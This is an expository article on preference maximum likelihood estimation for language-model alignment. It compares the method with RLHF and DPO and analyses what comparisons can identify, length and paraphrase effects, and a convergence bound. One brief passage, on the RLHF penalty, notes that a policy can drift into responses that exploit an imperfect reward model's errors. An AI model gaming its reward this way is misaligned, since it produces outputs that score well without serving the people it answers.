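# Preference maximum likelihood estimation as an alignment objective for language models: theoretical guarantees and limits

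## What does it mean to fit a language model to preferences by maximum likelihood?

Preference maximum likelihood estimation (PMLE) is a method for aligning a language model, or adjusting it so that its responses come closer to what people want. The training data are human choices between pairs of responses, and PMLE selects the model under which those choices are most probable. It assumes that the choices reflect an ideal language model, with people preferring a response more often the more probable it is under the ideal model. PMLE shares most of its components with two older methods that learn from the same kind of data, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO).

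### Policies and preference pairs

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) define the model by that product in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*. The model is then a *policy*, π(a|x), which is a probability distribution over responses a to a prompt x. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Here an action is a complete response.

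Developers first train the policy on a huge body of text by *maximum likelihood*, a general statistical method that chooses the model parameters under which the observed data have the highest probability. In this first phase, called pre-training, the observations are the next tokens of documents. The probability of many independent observations is a product of many small numbers, so in practice developers minimise the average of −ln(probability), called the *loss*, which gives the same parameters. PMLE applies the same method to human choices.

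The training that follows is called post-training. *WildTrace* (2026) lists three typical components: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates well-written answers; DPO; and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for desirable outputs and penalises it for undesirable ones (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Recipes from autumn 2026 arrange these components differently. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes eight stages and keeps RLHF for the last, to improve open-ended answers that no automatic checker can verify. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) uses five rounds of reinforcement learning, then a short DPO stage on roughly 1,000 preference pairs. Learning from comparisons is therefore now one component among several, and in both of these recipes it comes last.

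Comparisons are practical because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, and because qualities such as tone or politeness are hard to pin down in a single correct response (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). In their example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many models, two models were asked who the president of South Africa is. Flan-T5-XXL replied "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer. Such a record is called a *preference pair* and consists of a prompt x, a chosen response a⁺ and a rejected response a⁻. Theoretical analyses usually assume that both responses come from one *sampling model*, μ, which may or may not be the model being trained.

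### The Bradley–Terry model

A preference pair records which response won and nothing about the margin. People also disagree, with each other and sometimes with themselves, so a statistical treatment has to attach a probability to each outcome. The usual choice is the *Bradley–Terry model*. It gives every response a score r(x,a) and assumes

P(a preferred to b | x) = σ(r(x,a) − r(x,b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

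The function σ is the *logistic function*, which turns any number into a probability. Its value is 1/2 at 0, near 1 for large positive numbers, and near 0 for large negative numbers. The difference between two responses' scores is therefore the logarithm of the odds that the first beats the second.

Suppose a prompt has exactly three possible responses, a, b and c, and people prefer a to b with probability 0.8, b to c with probability 2/3, and a to c with probability 8/9. As odds, these are 4 to 1, 2 to 1 and 8 to 1. The scores ln 8 (about 2.08) for a, ln 2 (about 0.69) for b and 0 for c reproduce all three probabilities. For example, the difference between the scores of a and b is ln 8 − ln 2 = ln 4, and σ(ln 4) = 0.8.

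If the odds are 4 to 1 for a over b and 2 to 1 for b over c, the Bradley–Terry model requires odds of 8 to 1 for a over c. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, call this multiplication rule "transitivity of odds", a condition from which I. J. Good derived the whole model in 1955. The rule is a substantive assumption about how people choose, and their choices can violate it. Setting c's score to zero is only a convention. Adding the same constant to every score leaves every difference unchanged, so comparisons can never determine the overall level, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) note in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*

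Ernst Zermelo proposed the model for chess tournaments in the late 1920s, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, gives each item a positive "worth" w, with the worths summing to one, so that item i beats item j with probability w_i/(w_i + w_j). A score is then the logarithm of a worth. One of Bradley's examples is a taste test of four versions of the same product, with 372 comparisons in all. Maximum likelihood gives the four versions worths of about 0.11, 0.52, 0.23 and 0.14. Tasters preferred the second version to the first in 112 of 140 trials, and the fitted model predicts about 116. The worths also imply that the third version would beat the fourth about 62% of the time, although nobody compared those two. Bradley's test of fit gave no reason to doubt the model on these data, but it could not check that prediction.

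Worths that are positive and sum to one form a probability distribution over the items, just as a language model is a probability distribution over responses. PMLE treats the model's response probabilities as worths, although the field came to this approach indirectly, through work on reward models.

### Reward learning, RLHF and DPO

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied comparisons to deep reinforcement learning on a larger scale, in video games and simulated robotics. People watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and chose the behaviour they preferred. A neural network learned to score behaviour by maximum likelihood under the Bradley–Terry model, modified to assume a 10% chance that the person answers at random. Reinforcement learning then trained the agent to earn a high predicted score. About an hour of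 human time was enough to teach novel behaviours such as a backflip, for which nobody had a ready scoring formula. The paper compares its scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts each player's chance of winning.

RLHF for language models follows the same two-stage plan, usually after supervised fine-tuning. The first stage fits a *reward model* r(x,a), typically a language model whose final layer has made way for one that outputs a single number. Its loss is the average over preference pairs of

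−ln σ(r(x,a⁺) − r(x,a⁻)),

which is the negative log-likelihood of the recorded choices under the Bradley–Terry model. The next stage adjusts the policy by reinforcement learning to maximise the *RLHF objective*

E[r(x,a)] − β KL(π(·|x) ‖ π₀(·|x)),

where the expectation E runs over prompts x and over responses a that the policy π itself generates. The *reference model* π₀ is the fine-tuned model from which this training starts. The last term is a penalty for moving away from it, and β sets the penalty's weight.

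KL stands for *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. For distributions p and q over responses,

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) ln[p(a)/q(a)],

with the sum over all responses a. It is the average log-ratio of the two probabilities on responses drawn from p. It equals zero when p and q are identical and is positive otherwise, and swapping p and q generally changes its value.

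The running example shows why the penalty is needed. A policy that always answers a earns an expected reward of ln 8, about 2.08. A policy that answers a, b and c with probabilities 8/11, 2/11 and 1/11 earns about 1.64. Without the penalty, the objective therefore selects the policy that never answers b or c, even though one person in five prefers b to a. The policy can also drift into responses that exploit the errors of an imperfect reward model without being any better, as Liu and colleagues describe.

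Reinforcement learning is expensive, since the policy has to keep generating responses during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, minimises the average over preference pairs of

−ln σ(β ln[π(a⁺|x)/π₀(a⁺|x)] − β ln[π(a⁻|x)/π₀(a⁻|x)]).

This has the same form as the reward model's loss, with β ln[π(a|x)/π₀(a|x)] in place of r(x,a). That quantity is the *implicit reward*, a score computed from a policy's own probabilities. It is high when training has made a response much more probable than it was under the reference model. A short derivation, given with the comparison of the two objectives, shows why this substitution corresponds to the RLHF objective. In the 2023 experiments, on models of up to six billion parameters, DPO did at least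 as well as RLHF at sentiment control, summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

### The PMLE assumption and its loss

In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) argue that training a reward model on comparisons teaches it a probability distribution over responses. This is the converse of the DPO paper's claim that a language model is implicitly a reward model. They suppose that an annotator has an "implicit preference distribution" p* and prefers a to b with probability p*(a)/(p*(a) + p*(b)), which is Bradley's formula with probabilities in place of worths. They prove that if every pair has some chance of being compared, the best-fitting reward r satisfies e^r ∝ p*. In a simulation, they gave a synthetic annotator a distribution with two peaks over the numbers from −10 to 10, collected 32,768 comparisons and trained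 a small network on them as a reward model. Its exponentiated scores, rescaled to sum to one, closely followed both peaks.

If the reward is a log-probability up to a constant, a separate reward model seems unnecessary. We can set r(x,a) = ln π(a|x) and fit the policy directly. This also fixes the free constant, because a policy's probabilities must sum to one. *Shattering the Agent-Environment Interface for Fine-Tuning Inclusive Language Models* (2023) had proposed a method based on this choice earlier that year, aiming to preserve the spread of responses across a population instead of collapsing towards a single best response, as other methods do.

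In 2025 Yun, Kim and colleagues, in *Alignment as Distribution Learning*, made this idea the basis of a general theory. Their complaint about RLHF is that "reward plus penalty" has no justification of its own and pulls towards deterministic policies, a fault they also find in DPO. They start from an explicit assumption about where preferences come from. There is a *target model* π*, the ideal language model that the preference data reveal, and people choose according to

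P(a preferred to b | x) = π*(a|x)^γ / (π*(a|x)^γ + π*(b|x)^γ).

The exponent γ > 0 converts ratios of response probabilities into odds of winning. If π* produces a four times as often as b, people prefer a with odds of 4 to 1 when γ = 1, 16 to 1 when γ = 2, and 2 to 1 when γ = 1/2. So γ is larger for annotators who notice small differences and choose consistently than for noisy ones. In the Bradley–Terry model, the score of response a to prompt x is γ ln π*(a|x). When γ = 1, the response probabilities are exactly Bradley's worths, distributed over every possible response to the prompt.

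PMLE then replaces the unknown π* by a candidate policy π and looks for the candidate that makes the recorded choices most probable. Its loss is the average over preference pairs of

−ln σ(γ ln[π(a⁺|x)/π(a⁻|x)]).

In their experiments, Yun and colleagues add the penalty β KL(π ‖ π₀), averaged over prompts, to this loss. The same penalty is used in RLHF, and it keeps the policy near the reference model while data are limited. Their convergence guarantee for PMLE is for the loss without the penalty. PMLE scores a response by its probability under the policy, whereas DPO scores it by how much more probable it is under the policy than under the reference model.

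A small example shows how the loss works. Let γ = 1, and suppose annotators have made eight choices about the three responses of the running example. They chose a over b four times, b over a once, b over c twice and c over b once. These counts match the true probabilities exactly to keep the arithmetic simple, but real samples would be noisier. Suppose one candidate policy, π₁, answers a, b and c with probabilities 8/11, 2/11 and 1/11, and another, π₂, answers them with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

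| Recorded choice | Times | Probability under π₁ | Probability under π₂ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a over b | 4 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| b over a | 1 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| b over c | 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| c over b | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| **Average loss** | 8 | **0.551** | **0.600** |

The average loss of π₁ is the sum of −ln of each probability, weighted by its count, divided by eight: (4 × 0.223 + 1.609 + 2 × 0.405 + 1.099)/8 = 0.551. A policy that gave all three responses equal probability would assign probability 1/2 to each outcome of every comparison, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.693. Both candidates have a lower loss than that, and PMLE selects π₁ because its loss is the lower of the two.

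Two features of this example carry over to real data. First, the loss of π₁ is far from zero, although no policy could do better on these eight records, because the annotators were inconsistent and training cannot remove that inconsistency. Second, a sample this small gives weak evidence. The eight choices are only about one and a half times as probable under π₁ as under π₂, so a slightly different sample could have reversed the ranking. If the same proportions held over 800 choices, the ratio would exceed 10¹⁶. Annotators never compared a with c in this sample, but π₁ still predicts that a would win eight times in nine, which matches the rate in the example's full description.

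With γ = 1 and no other possible responses, π₁ is in fact the target model of the example. In general nobody knows π*, and the theory has to say how close a fitted policy comes to it. KL divergence can measure this in two directions. *Forward KL*, KL(π* ‖ π), becomes large when the policy misses something the target does. *Reverse KL*, KL(π ‖ π*), becomes large when the policy does something the target does not. (Terminology varies: Zeng and colleagues use "forward" for the penalty KL(π ‖ π₀), in which the policy being trained comes first.)

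One KL divergence can be small while the other is infinite. Suppose a policy answers a with probability 0.8, b with probability 0.2 and c never. Its reverse KL from π₁ is ln 1.1, about 0.10, but its forward KL is infinite because π₁ gives c with probability 1/11. Suppose a second policy puts half its probability on a fourth response that π₁ never gives, and divides the other half among a, b and c in the same proportions as π₁. Its forward KL is only ln 2, about 0.69, but its reverse KL is infinite. A guarantee on only one of these divergences may therefore permit a failure that users would notice at once.

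Yun and colleagues prove that PMLE's error in the forward direction shrinks towards zero as preference pairs accumulate. The proof relies on assumptions about the annotators, policies and data. We therefore need to know which assumptions make the fitted policy approach π*, and when π* is the model that people wanted.

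## What would unlimited preference data recover?

If annotators could compare unlimited pairs of responses, sampling error would disappear and PMLE would find its best-fitting policy exactly. That policy would still depend partly on the assumption that links preference to probability, because the comparisons determine how strongly people prefer one response to another but not how often a model should give each one. For long texts, this assumption has some strange consequences.

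### What the comparisons determine

Pukdee and colleagues begin with the data and postpone every assumption about scores. In a very large collection of preference pairs, one can count how often annotators compared responses a and b to a prompt, and what share of those comparisons a won. Call that share ω. A Bradley–Terry model, such as a PMLE policy, predicts some probability p for the same event. With unlimited data, they prove, the average loss equals

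constant + E[KL(ω ‖ p)].

Here KL(ω ‖ p) is the divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability ω and one that lands heads with probability p. The expectation E weights each pair of responses by how often annotators compare them. The constant reflects the annotators' inconsistency and is the same for every model.

On the eight choices about responses a, b and c from the earlier example, policy π₁ had a loss of 0.551 and policy π₂ a loss of 0.600. Since π₁ predicts both shares exactly, its divergences are zero and its loss equals the constant in the formula. π₂ predicts 2/3 for a over b, where the true share is 0.8, which gives a divergence of 0.044. It predicts 1/2 for b over c, where the true share is 2/3, which gives a divergence of 0.057. Five of the eight comparisons involve the first pair and three the second, so the weighted average divergence is 0.049, which is the gap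 between the two losses.

Fitting is therefore a *projection* that picks the candidate whose predicted choices are closest to the real ones. If some set of Bradley–Terry scores reproduces every share, the fit recovers the right probability for every pair that annotators compare. Otherwise, the fit is a compromise that gives more weight to pairs that are compared more often.

Pukdee and colleagues tested this on synthetic choices among 16 items. They built one set of choices that obeys the Bradley–Terry model and another that breaks it, with the same best-fitting scores for both. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the typical error in the learned scores fell from about 0.25 to 0.10 for the first set and to 0.07 for the second. The average error in the predicted win probabilities fell below 0.03 for the first set but was still 0.066 for the second, and more data could not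 have removed the second set's error entirely.

The projection minimizes the distance between predicted and actual choices, not the distance between the policy and the target as distributions over responses. A policy can therefore match every choice perfectly and still give responses at the wrong rates.

A reward model's scores have a free constant for each prompt, because annotators only compare answers to the same prompt. If the model scores a poem at 3 and the answer to an algebra problem at 2, those scores don't show which is better. PMLE fixes each constant by requiring the probabilities of a prompt's responses to sum to one.

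That condition works only if comparisons link all the responses. The responses to a prompt form a graph, with a line between any two that annotators have compared. A single ranking of all the items requires this graph to be connected, as Fang, Han and colleagues note in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (2026). For example, if annotators compare a only with b, at odds of 4 to 1, and c only with d, at odds of 2 to 1, then with γ = 1 a policy that gives the four responses probabilities of 0.40, 0.10, 0.33 and 0.17 fits perfectly. So does a policy that keeps the same odds within each pair but puts 99% of its probability on a and b, or 1%. There are two unknown constants, one for each pair, and only one condition to fix them. Comparing b with c often enough would determine how to divide the probability between the pairs.

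In the setting that Yun and colleagues analyse, the gap closes as the data grows, because both responses in each pair are independent draws from the sampling model. With unlimited data, annotators eventually compare every pair that this model can produce, but responses that it never produces stay outside the graph.

A hundred responses in a connected graph form 4,950 pairs, each with its own preference probability, but the Bradley–Terry model has only 99 free parameters by Fang and colleagues' count. A probability distribution over a hundred responses also has 99, because the probabilities must sum to 1. For a given γ, each set of Bradley–Terry preferences thus corresponds to exactly one policy, but comparisons carry no information about γ.

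### Why comparisons cannot determine γ

Under the PMLE assumption, the score of response a is s(a) = γ ln π*(a|x), plus a constant. Solving for the target gives

π*(a|x) ∝ exp(s(a)/γ).

In the running example, the scores of a, b and c are ln 8, ln 2 and 0. The target is therefore proportional to 8^(1/γ), 2^(1/γ) and 1. If γ = 1, the proportions are 8 to 2 to 1. If γ = 0.5, they are the squares of these numbers, 64 to 4 to 1. If γ = 2, they are the square roots, about 2.83 to 1.41 to 1. Dividing by the totals gives three different target models:

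| γ | π*(a) | π*(b) | π*(c) | Predicted share for a over b | Predicted share for b over c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

The last two columns do not vary, because a change in γ cancels the change in the probabilities. All three policies have a loss of 0.551 on the eight recorded choices, and their losses would still be equal however many choices were recorded. More data would make the estimates of the scores more precise but would not reduce the uncertainty about γ.

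The same ambiguity appears in *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), a paper on personalising models. It models a person's choices using a set of reward weights divided by a "temperature" that expresses how inconsistently the person chooses. Doubling both the weights and the temperature changes no choice probability. The paper fixes the scale of the weights by requiring them to sum to one, so sufficiently varied choices determine the temperature. In PMLE, requiring the probabilities to sum to one fixes the additive constant in the scores but not their scale, because scores divided by any γ can still be exponentiated and rescaled to sum to one.

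So γ has to come from somewhere else. Yun and colleagues treat it as a hyperparameter, a setting the developer chooses before training, and say it is typically below one. For PMLE they used γ = 0.01 when training models to summarise and γ = 0.005 for general chat. In the summarisation experiments they also tested a related method with a separate reward model, using γ = 0.1.

Taken literally, these values of γ imply very different targets for the same annotators. If people prefer a to b at odds of 4 to 1, then with γ = 0.1 response a is about a million times as likely as b under the target (4¹⁰). With γ = 0.01 the ratio is 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, and even a preference of 51% to 49% becomes a ratio of 55 to 1. One of the paper's criticisms of RLHF is that it pulls towards deterministic policies, but with γ this small the PMLE target is also nearly deterministic wherever annotators have a clear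 preference, although the other responses keep some probability.

If the annotators' true exponent is γ* but the developer fits with γ, then with unlimited data the fitted model converges to π* raised to the power γ*/γ and rescaled. This is sharper than the target π* if γ is too small and flatter if it is too large. The convergence guarantee for PMLE assumes that the developer has the right value.

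The choice of γ also reflects how we interpret disagreement among annotators. For the question about South Africa's president, suppose nine annotators in ten prefer the answer "Cyril Ramaphosa" to the answer "Jacob Zuma". If those are the only two responses and γ = 1, the ideal model names Zuma 10% of the time. With γ = 0.5 it does so about once in 82 answers, and with γ = 0.1 about once in 3.5 billion. Choosing a small γ in effect treats the minority preference as a mistake, which seems right here. Now suppose the prompt asks for a weekend walk, and nine people in ten prefer the coast to the forest. The tenth person isn't mistaken, and a model that suggests the forest one time in ten may be what a varied population wants. Because the preference data look identical in the two cases, a single γ for all prompts has to treat them alike.

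Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) make a similar distinction in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. They argue for the policy that makes each response's probability proportional to e^r, where r is its reward. This policy is the PMLE target with γ = 1. In one of their examples, a restaurant chain deciding between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish needs to know whether its customers split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80, and a model that always gives the majority's choice would hide the split. They recommend this policy only for prompts without a single correct answer, and they leave open how to identify those prompts.

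Data other than preferences could determine γ. Suppose a developer also had answers known to be random draws from the target model, for instance because trusted experts had written them. If a appeared four times as often as b among these answers, a 4-to-1 preference would imply γ = 1. If a appeared sixteen times as often, the same preference would imply γ = 0.5. Restricting the class of candidate policies could also determine γ, but only because the developer had excluded the other candidates in advance.

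### Should a preferred response be a more probable one?

As a description of choices, the PMLE link is no stronger than the Bradley–Terry model. For any finite list of responses, exponentiating the scores and normalizing them gives a distribution, so every Bradley–Terry annotator behaves as if choosing according to some π*. The link adds the claim that this π* is the model that should answer users.

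Yun and colleagues defend the link by comparing PMLE with methods that leave it implicit. DPO also ties preferences to a policy, but only through the RLHF objective and an assumption that the class of candidate policies contains every possible distribution. PMLE starts with an explicit ideal model and specifies how choices depend on it. This is an advantage for theory, because a convergence theorem requires a definite target and a stated assumption is easier to dispute, but it is not evidence that the assumption is true.

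Dumoulin and colleagues offer a psychological reason to believe that preference data can recover an annotator's implicit distribution p*. In their model, the annotator chooses according to p*, following what mathematical psychologists call the Luce choice rule. In 2007, Adam Sanborn and Thomas Griffiths based an experimental method on this rule. A participant repeatedly chooses between a current item and a proposed replacement. If the participant follows the rule, the sequence of winners eventually becomes a random sample from p*, so researchers can infer the distribution from the choices.

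This support is indirect. Later researchers applied the method to people's mental categories, where asking which picture is a better example of a category is already close to asking which is more typical. An annotator who decides which of two medical answers is more helpful is judging quality, and need not have any view on how often a good doctor would give each one. Dumoulin and colleagues themselves call the choice of rule essentially an empirical question, and add that even if the rule holds, the implicit distribution is not obviously a good policy.

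They also show how many alternatives there are. Suppose annotators score a response by

f(a) ln p*(a) + g(a),

where f is positive and both f and g may depend on the response. If the model uses the same f and g as the annotators, the best fit is exactly p*. PMLE corresponds to f = γ and g = 0. In DPO, f = β and g = −β ln π₀(a), which would suit annotators who judge how far a response improves on the reference model. Each choice of f and g can reproduce the same preferences while implying a different target. The uncertainty about γ is thus one case of a wider problem, and unlimited comparisons cannot resolve any of it.

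Artificial preference data are a clear example of the link failing without any sign in the fit. A developer can have a strong model write every winning response and a weak model write every losing one. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if the two models write independently, the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly and a response's score is ln(p₊/p₋), where p₊ and p₋ are its probabilities under the strong and weak models.

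For example, suppose the strong model gives a, b and c with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the weak model gives them with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The ratios of strong to weak probabilities are 2, 0.5 and 1. With γ = 1, PMLE converges to probabilities of 0.57, 0.14 and 0.29. The resulting model gives c twice as often as b, although the strong model gives b three times as often as c. This happens because the score measures how much more common a response is among winners than among losers, so a response doesn't score higher just because both models give it often.

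### Long responses

The link is harder to defend for text than for a list of three responses, because PMLE treats every distinct string of tokens as a separate item, and there are very many of them. The calculations from here on are illustrations and do not come from Yun and colleagues' paper.

A *nat* is the unit of log-probability when the logarithm is natural. Suppose that the target model assigns good responses a log-probability of −1 nat per token, so that each token has a probability of about 0.37 on average. A 50-token response then has a log-probability of −50 and a 100-token response has −100, a gap due entirely to length rather than quality. With γ = 0.5 the scores differ by 25, and the link predicts that people prefer the shorter response with probability σ(25), so the longer one would win about once in 70 billion comparisons. With γ = 0.05 the shorter response wins with probability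 σ(2.5), or 0.92, and with γ = 0.01 it wins with probability 0.62.

Dumoulin and colleagues found the same effect in trained models. They trained a small language model only on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens, then used it as a synthetic annotator with the Luce choice rule, which is the link with γ = 1. Although this model rarely writes short sentences, it preferred sentences of at most 20 tokens to sentences of 30 or more about 97% of the time. They note that human annotators, if anything, tend to prefer slightly longer responses.

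The problem also arises in the opposite direction, from real choices to the fitted policy. Suppose annotators care about quality but not length. PMLE then has to give each good 100-token response the same probability as each good 50-token response. At 1 nat per token, there are roughly e⁵⁰ typical 50-token responses and e¹⁰⁰ typical 100-token responses, so the long responses together receive e⁵⁰ times as much probability as the short ones, and the model almost never gives a short answer.

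A common remedy is length normalisation, which divides a response's log-probability by its number of tokens. In the example, both responses then score −1 and each wins half the time. The synthetic annotator trained on long sentences also made more sensible choices under this rule, picking the short sentence only 5% of the time. If annotators follow the normalised rule, the best fit is still p*.

Normalisation has its own problems. If a 50-token response is padded with 50 tokens of stock phrases at only 0.2 nats each, its average negative log-probability falls from 1 nat per token to 0.6, and the padded version beats the original 60% of the time. For responses of 100 tokens, the normalised rule is also identical to the link with γ = 0.01, so a 4-to-1 preference between two such responses again implies a ratio of 4¹⁰⁰ in the target. Such small values of γ produce a target with very little variety,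 but they may work in practice because they keep the effect of length modest. The summaries in Yun and colleagues' experiments had at most 53 tokens, and between a 25-token and a 50-token summary at 1 nat per token, γ = 0.01 gives the shorter one only a 56% chance of winning.

### Paraphrases

Two equally good wordings of the same answer have equal scores, so the link gives them equal probability for any γ. A meaning therefore becomes more probable simply by having more wordings.

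Suppose ten paraphrases of response b, each as good as the original, replace it in the running example. People still prefer a to each paraphrase at odds of 4 to 1. With γ = 1, the worths are 8 for a, 2 for each paraphrase and 1 for c, for a total of 29. The probability of a drops from 0.73 to 0.28, and the paraphrases have a combined probability of 0.69. The fitted model now usually produces a paraphrase of b, even though people prefer a to each of them.

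Economists call this the red bus–blue bus problem, which Fang and colleagues mention as a standard objection to the axiom behind the Luce rule. A commuter is equally likely to drive or to take a red bus. The company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour. The axiom keeps the odds between the car and the red bus at 1 to 1, and the commuter does not care about colour, so each of the three options gets a probability of one third. Adding a bus that differs only in colour has raised the probability of travelling by bus from a half to two thirds.

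Lowering γ helps when people prefer one meaning to another. With γ = 0.5, the probability of a rises to 0.61, and with γ = 0.1 it is almost 1. When people are indifferent between two meanings, lowering γ doesn't change their relative probabilities, because equal scores stay equal after division by any γ. The meaning with ten wordings is then always ten times as probable as the meaning with one.

### Nonsense strings

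If annotators had no preferences, so that every comparison was a toss-up, the PMLE optimum would be the policy that gives every string up to some maximum length the same probability. This policy writes random tokens. Because PMLE defaults to this uniform distribution when there is no evidence, the comparisons have to supply all the information that distinguishes language from random text.

The preference data would have to supply a very large gap between fluent text and nonsense. The Llama-2 models have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which allows 32,000¹⁰⁰, or about e¹⁰³⁷, strings of 100 tokens. At 1 nat per token, only about e¹⁰⁰ of these are typical fluent responses. For the fluent responses to receive half of the total probability, each must be about e⁹³⁷ times as probable as each nonsense string, a lead of 937 nats. With γ = 1, people would have to choose fluent text over nonsense at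 odds of e⁹³⁷ to 1. No real annotator is that reliable. Even one misclick per million comparisons would limit the odds to about a million to one, a lead of only 14 nats.

A small γ makes the required odds more realistic. With γ = 0.01, a lead of 937 nats becomes a score difference of 9.4, which requires odds of only about 12,000 to 1. But no fixed γ works at every length, because the required lead grows with length. For a response of 1,000 tokens, the lead is about 9,370 nats, and the same γ would require odds of e⁹⁴ to 1.

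Xiao and colleagues had this kind of problem when they trained models towards the γ = 1 target. They replaced the KL penalty in RLHF with a bonus of −ln π(a|x), which rewards the policy for spreading its probability widely and contains no reference model. They report that the resulting models failed to write like people. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average number of nats per token. Low values generally indicate natural text. Perplexity was 2,344 for OPT-1.3B, against about 7 after ordinary RLHF. The gap was much smaller for the larger Llama-2-7B, at 7.15 against 5.48, so the damage depends heavily on the model.

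They suspect that the cause is the large number of meaningless strings, together with a reward model that generalises poorly to them. They therefore match preferences only within a set of meaningful responses and penalise everything outside it. With this change, the policy's divergence from the preference-matching target was 29% lower than under ordinary RLHF for Llama-2-7B and 41% lower for OPT-1.3B. However, the developer has to specify which responses count as meaningful, because the comparisons do not provide that information.

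The more usual solution is to restore the reference model as the starting point, as DPO does. Annotators without preferences would then leave the reference model unchanged. Paraphrases would share the probability that the reference model gives to their common meaning, instead of adding to it, and nonsense would start with almost no probability. But this gives up the guarantee of recovering π*. Dumoulin and colleagues show that if annotators follow the Luce rule, DPO converges to π₀ multiplied by p* to the power 1/β and rescaled, a blend of the annotators' preferences and the reference model's original behavior.

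PMLE can include the penalty β KL(π ‖ π₀), but Yun and colleagues gave it a weight of 0.00001 in the summarisation runs and zero in the chat runs. Their models could still write, but training began from a fluent model and made a single pass over the data with a low learning rate, which left little opportunity to drift towards random strings. Their quality is therefore weak evidence about the policy that PMLE would reach with unlimited data and complete optimisation.

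## How fast does the fitted model approach the target?

Because preference data is finite, a fitted policy misses the target even when every assumption behind PMLE holds. *Beyond RLHF* (Yun et al., 2025) bounds this error for any number n of preference pairs. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n, the usual rate for maximum likelihood. But it also contains a constant that becomes extremely large for text of realistic length, so it describes the trend but can't be used to work out how many comparisons to collect.

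### The theorem and its conditions

Let Π be the class of candidate policies, |Π| the number of candidates, and π̂ the candidate with the lowest PMLE loss on the n pairs. Yun and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

E[KL(π*(·|x) ‖ π̂(·|x))] ≤ K · (C_Π/γ²) · ln(|Π|/δ)/n.

The expectation is over prompts, and δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. C_Π is the coverage coefficient, and K is a constant that the published statement omits. Doubling the number of pairs halves the bound. The number of candidates matters much less because the bound depends only on its logarithm. With δ = 0.05, increasing the candidates from a thousand to a million raises ln(|Π|/δ) only from 9.9 to 16.8.

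The theorem has six conditions:

- The preference pairs are independent. For each prompt, the sampling model μ writes both responses independently, and annotators choose according to the PMLE link with the same γ that appears in the loss.
- The target π* is one of the candidates, and there are finitely many candidates. This is *realizability*.
- For every candidate and every response, ln π(a|x) lies within R of its average over responses from the sampling model. The difference from that average is the *centred* log-probability.
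- The coverage coefficient is finite. If a candidate's centred log-probabilities have some mean squared error on the sampling model's responses, their error on the target's responses is at most C_Π times as large.
- π̂ minimises the loss exactly.
- The loss has no KL penalty, so β = 0.

The factor 1/γ² reflects how noisy the annotators are. Their choices depend on γ ln π*, so an error in the estimated scores becomes an error 1/γ times as large in the log-probabilities. A developer cannot speed up learning by using a larger γ in the loss, because the fit would converge to the wrong target.

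### How the proof works

The proof starts with the preference probabilities, which the data reveal directly. A wrong candidate can win only if the recorded choices happen to be at least as probable under it as under the target. If its predicted preference probabilities have a mean squared error of Δ, the chance of such an accident is at most e^(−nΔ/4). Summed over all candidates, the chance is at most |Π|e^(−nΔ/4), which equals δ when

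Δ = 4 ln(|Π|/δ)/n.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the fitted model's mean squared error is at most this bound. With 1,000 candidates, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 pairs, the bound is 0.004, so a predicted preference is typically off by at most about six percentage points. The theorem would be quite practical if it were only about predicting choices.

Next, the proof converts errors in preference probabilities into errors in scores by inverting the logistic function σ. This is expensive where σ is flat. Raising a score difference from 0 to 1 changes the preference probability from 0.50 to 0.73, but raising it from 5 to 6 changes it only from 0.993 to 0.998. A small error in a lopsided preference can therefore hide a large error in the scores. Lemma 8 of the paper makes this precise. For any two score differences u and v,

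|σ(u) − σ(v)| ≥ ¼ e^(−m) |u − v|,

where m is the larger of |u| and |v|. Boundedness keeps score differences below 2γR, so squaring the inequality shows that the squared error in a score difference is at most 16e^(4γR) times the squared error in the preference probability.

The published proof has 4 here instead of 16 because it squares the exponential but not the ¼. This makes the published constant four times too small but does not affect the 1/n rate. With the correction, the mean squared error of the centred scores on the sampling model's responses is at most 32e^(4γR) ln(|Π|/δ)/n.

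Coverage then bounds the error on the target's responses by C_Π times this error. C_Π is large if the target often gives responses that the sampling model rarely produces. Dividing by γ² turns squared errors in scores into squared errors in log-probabilities.

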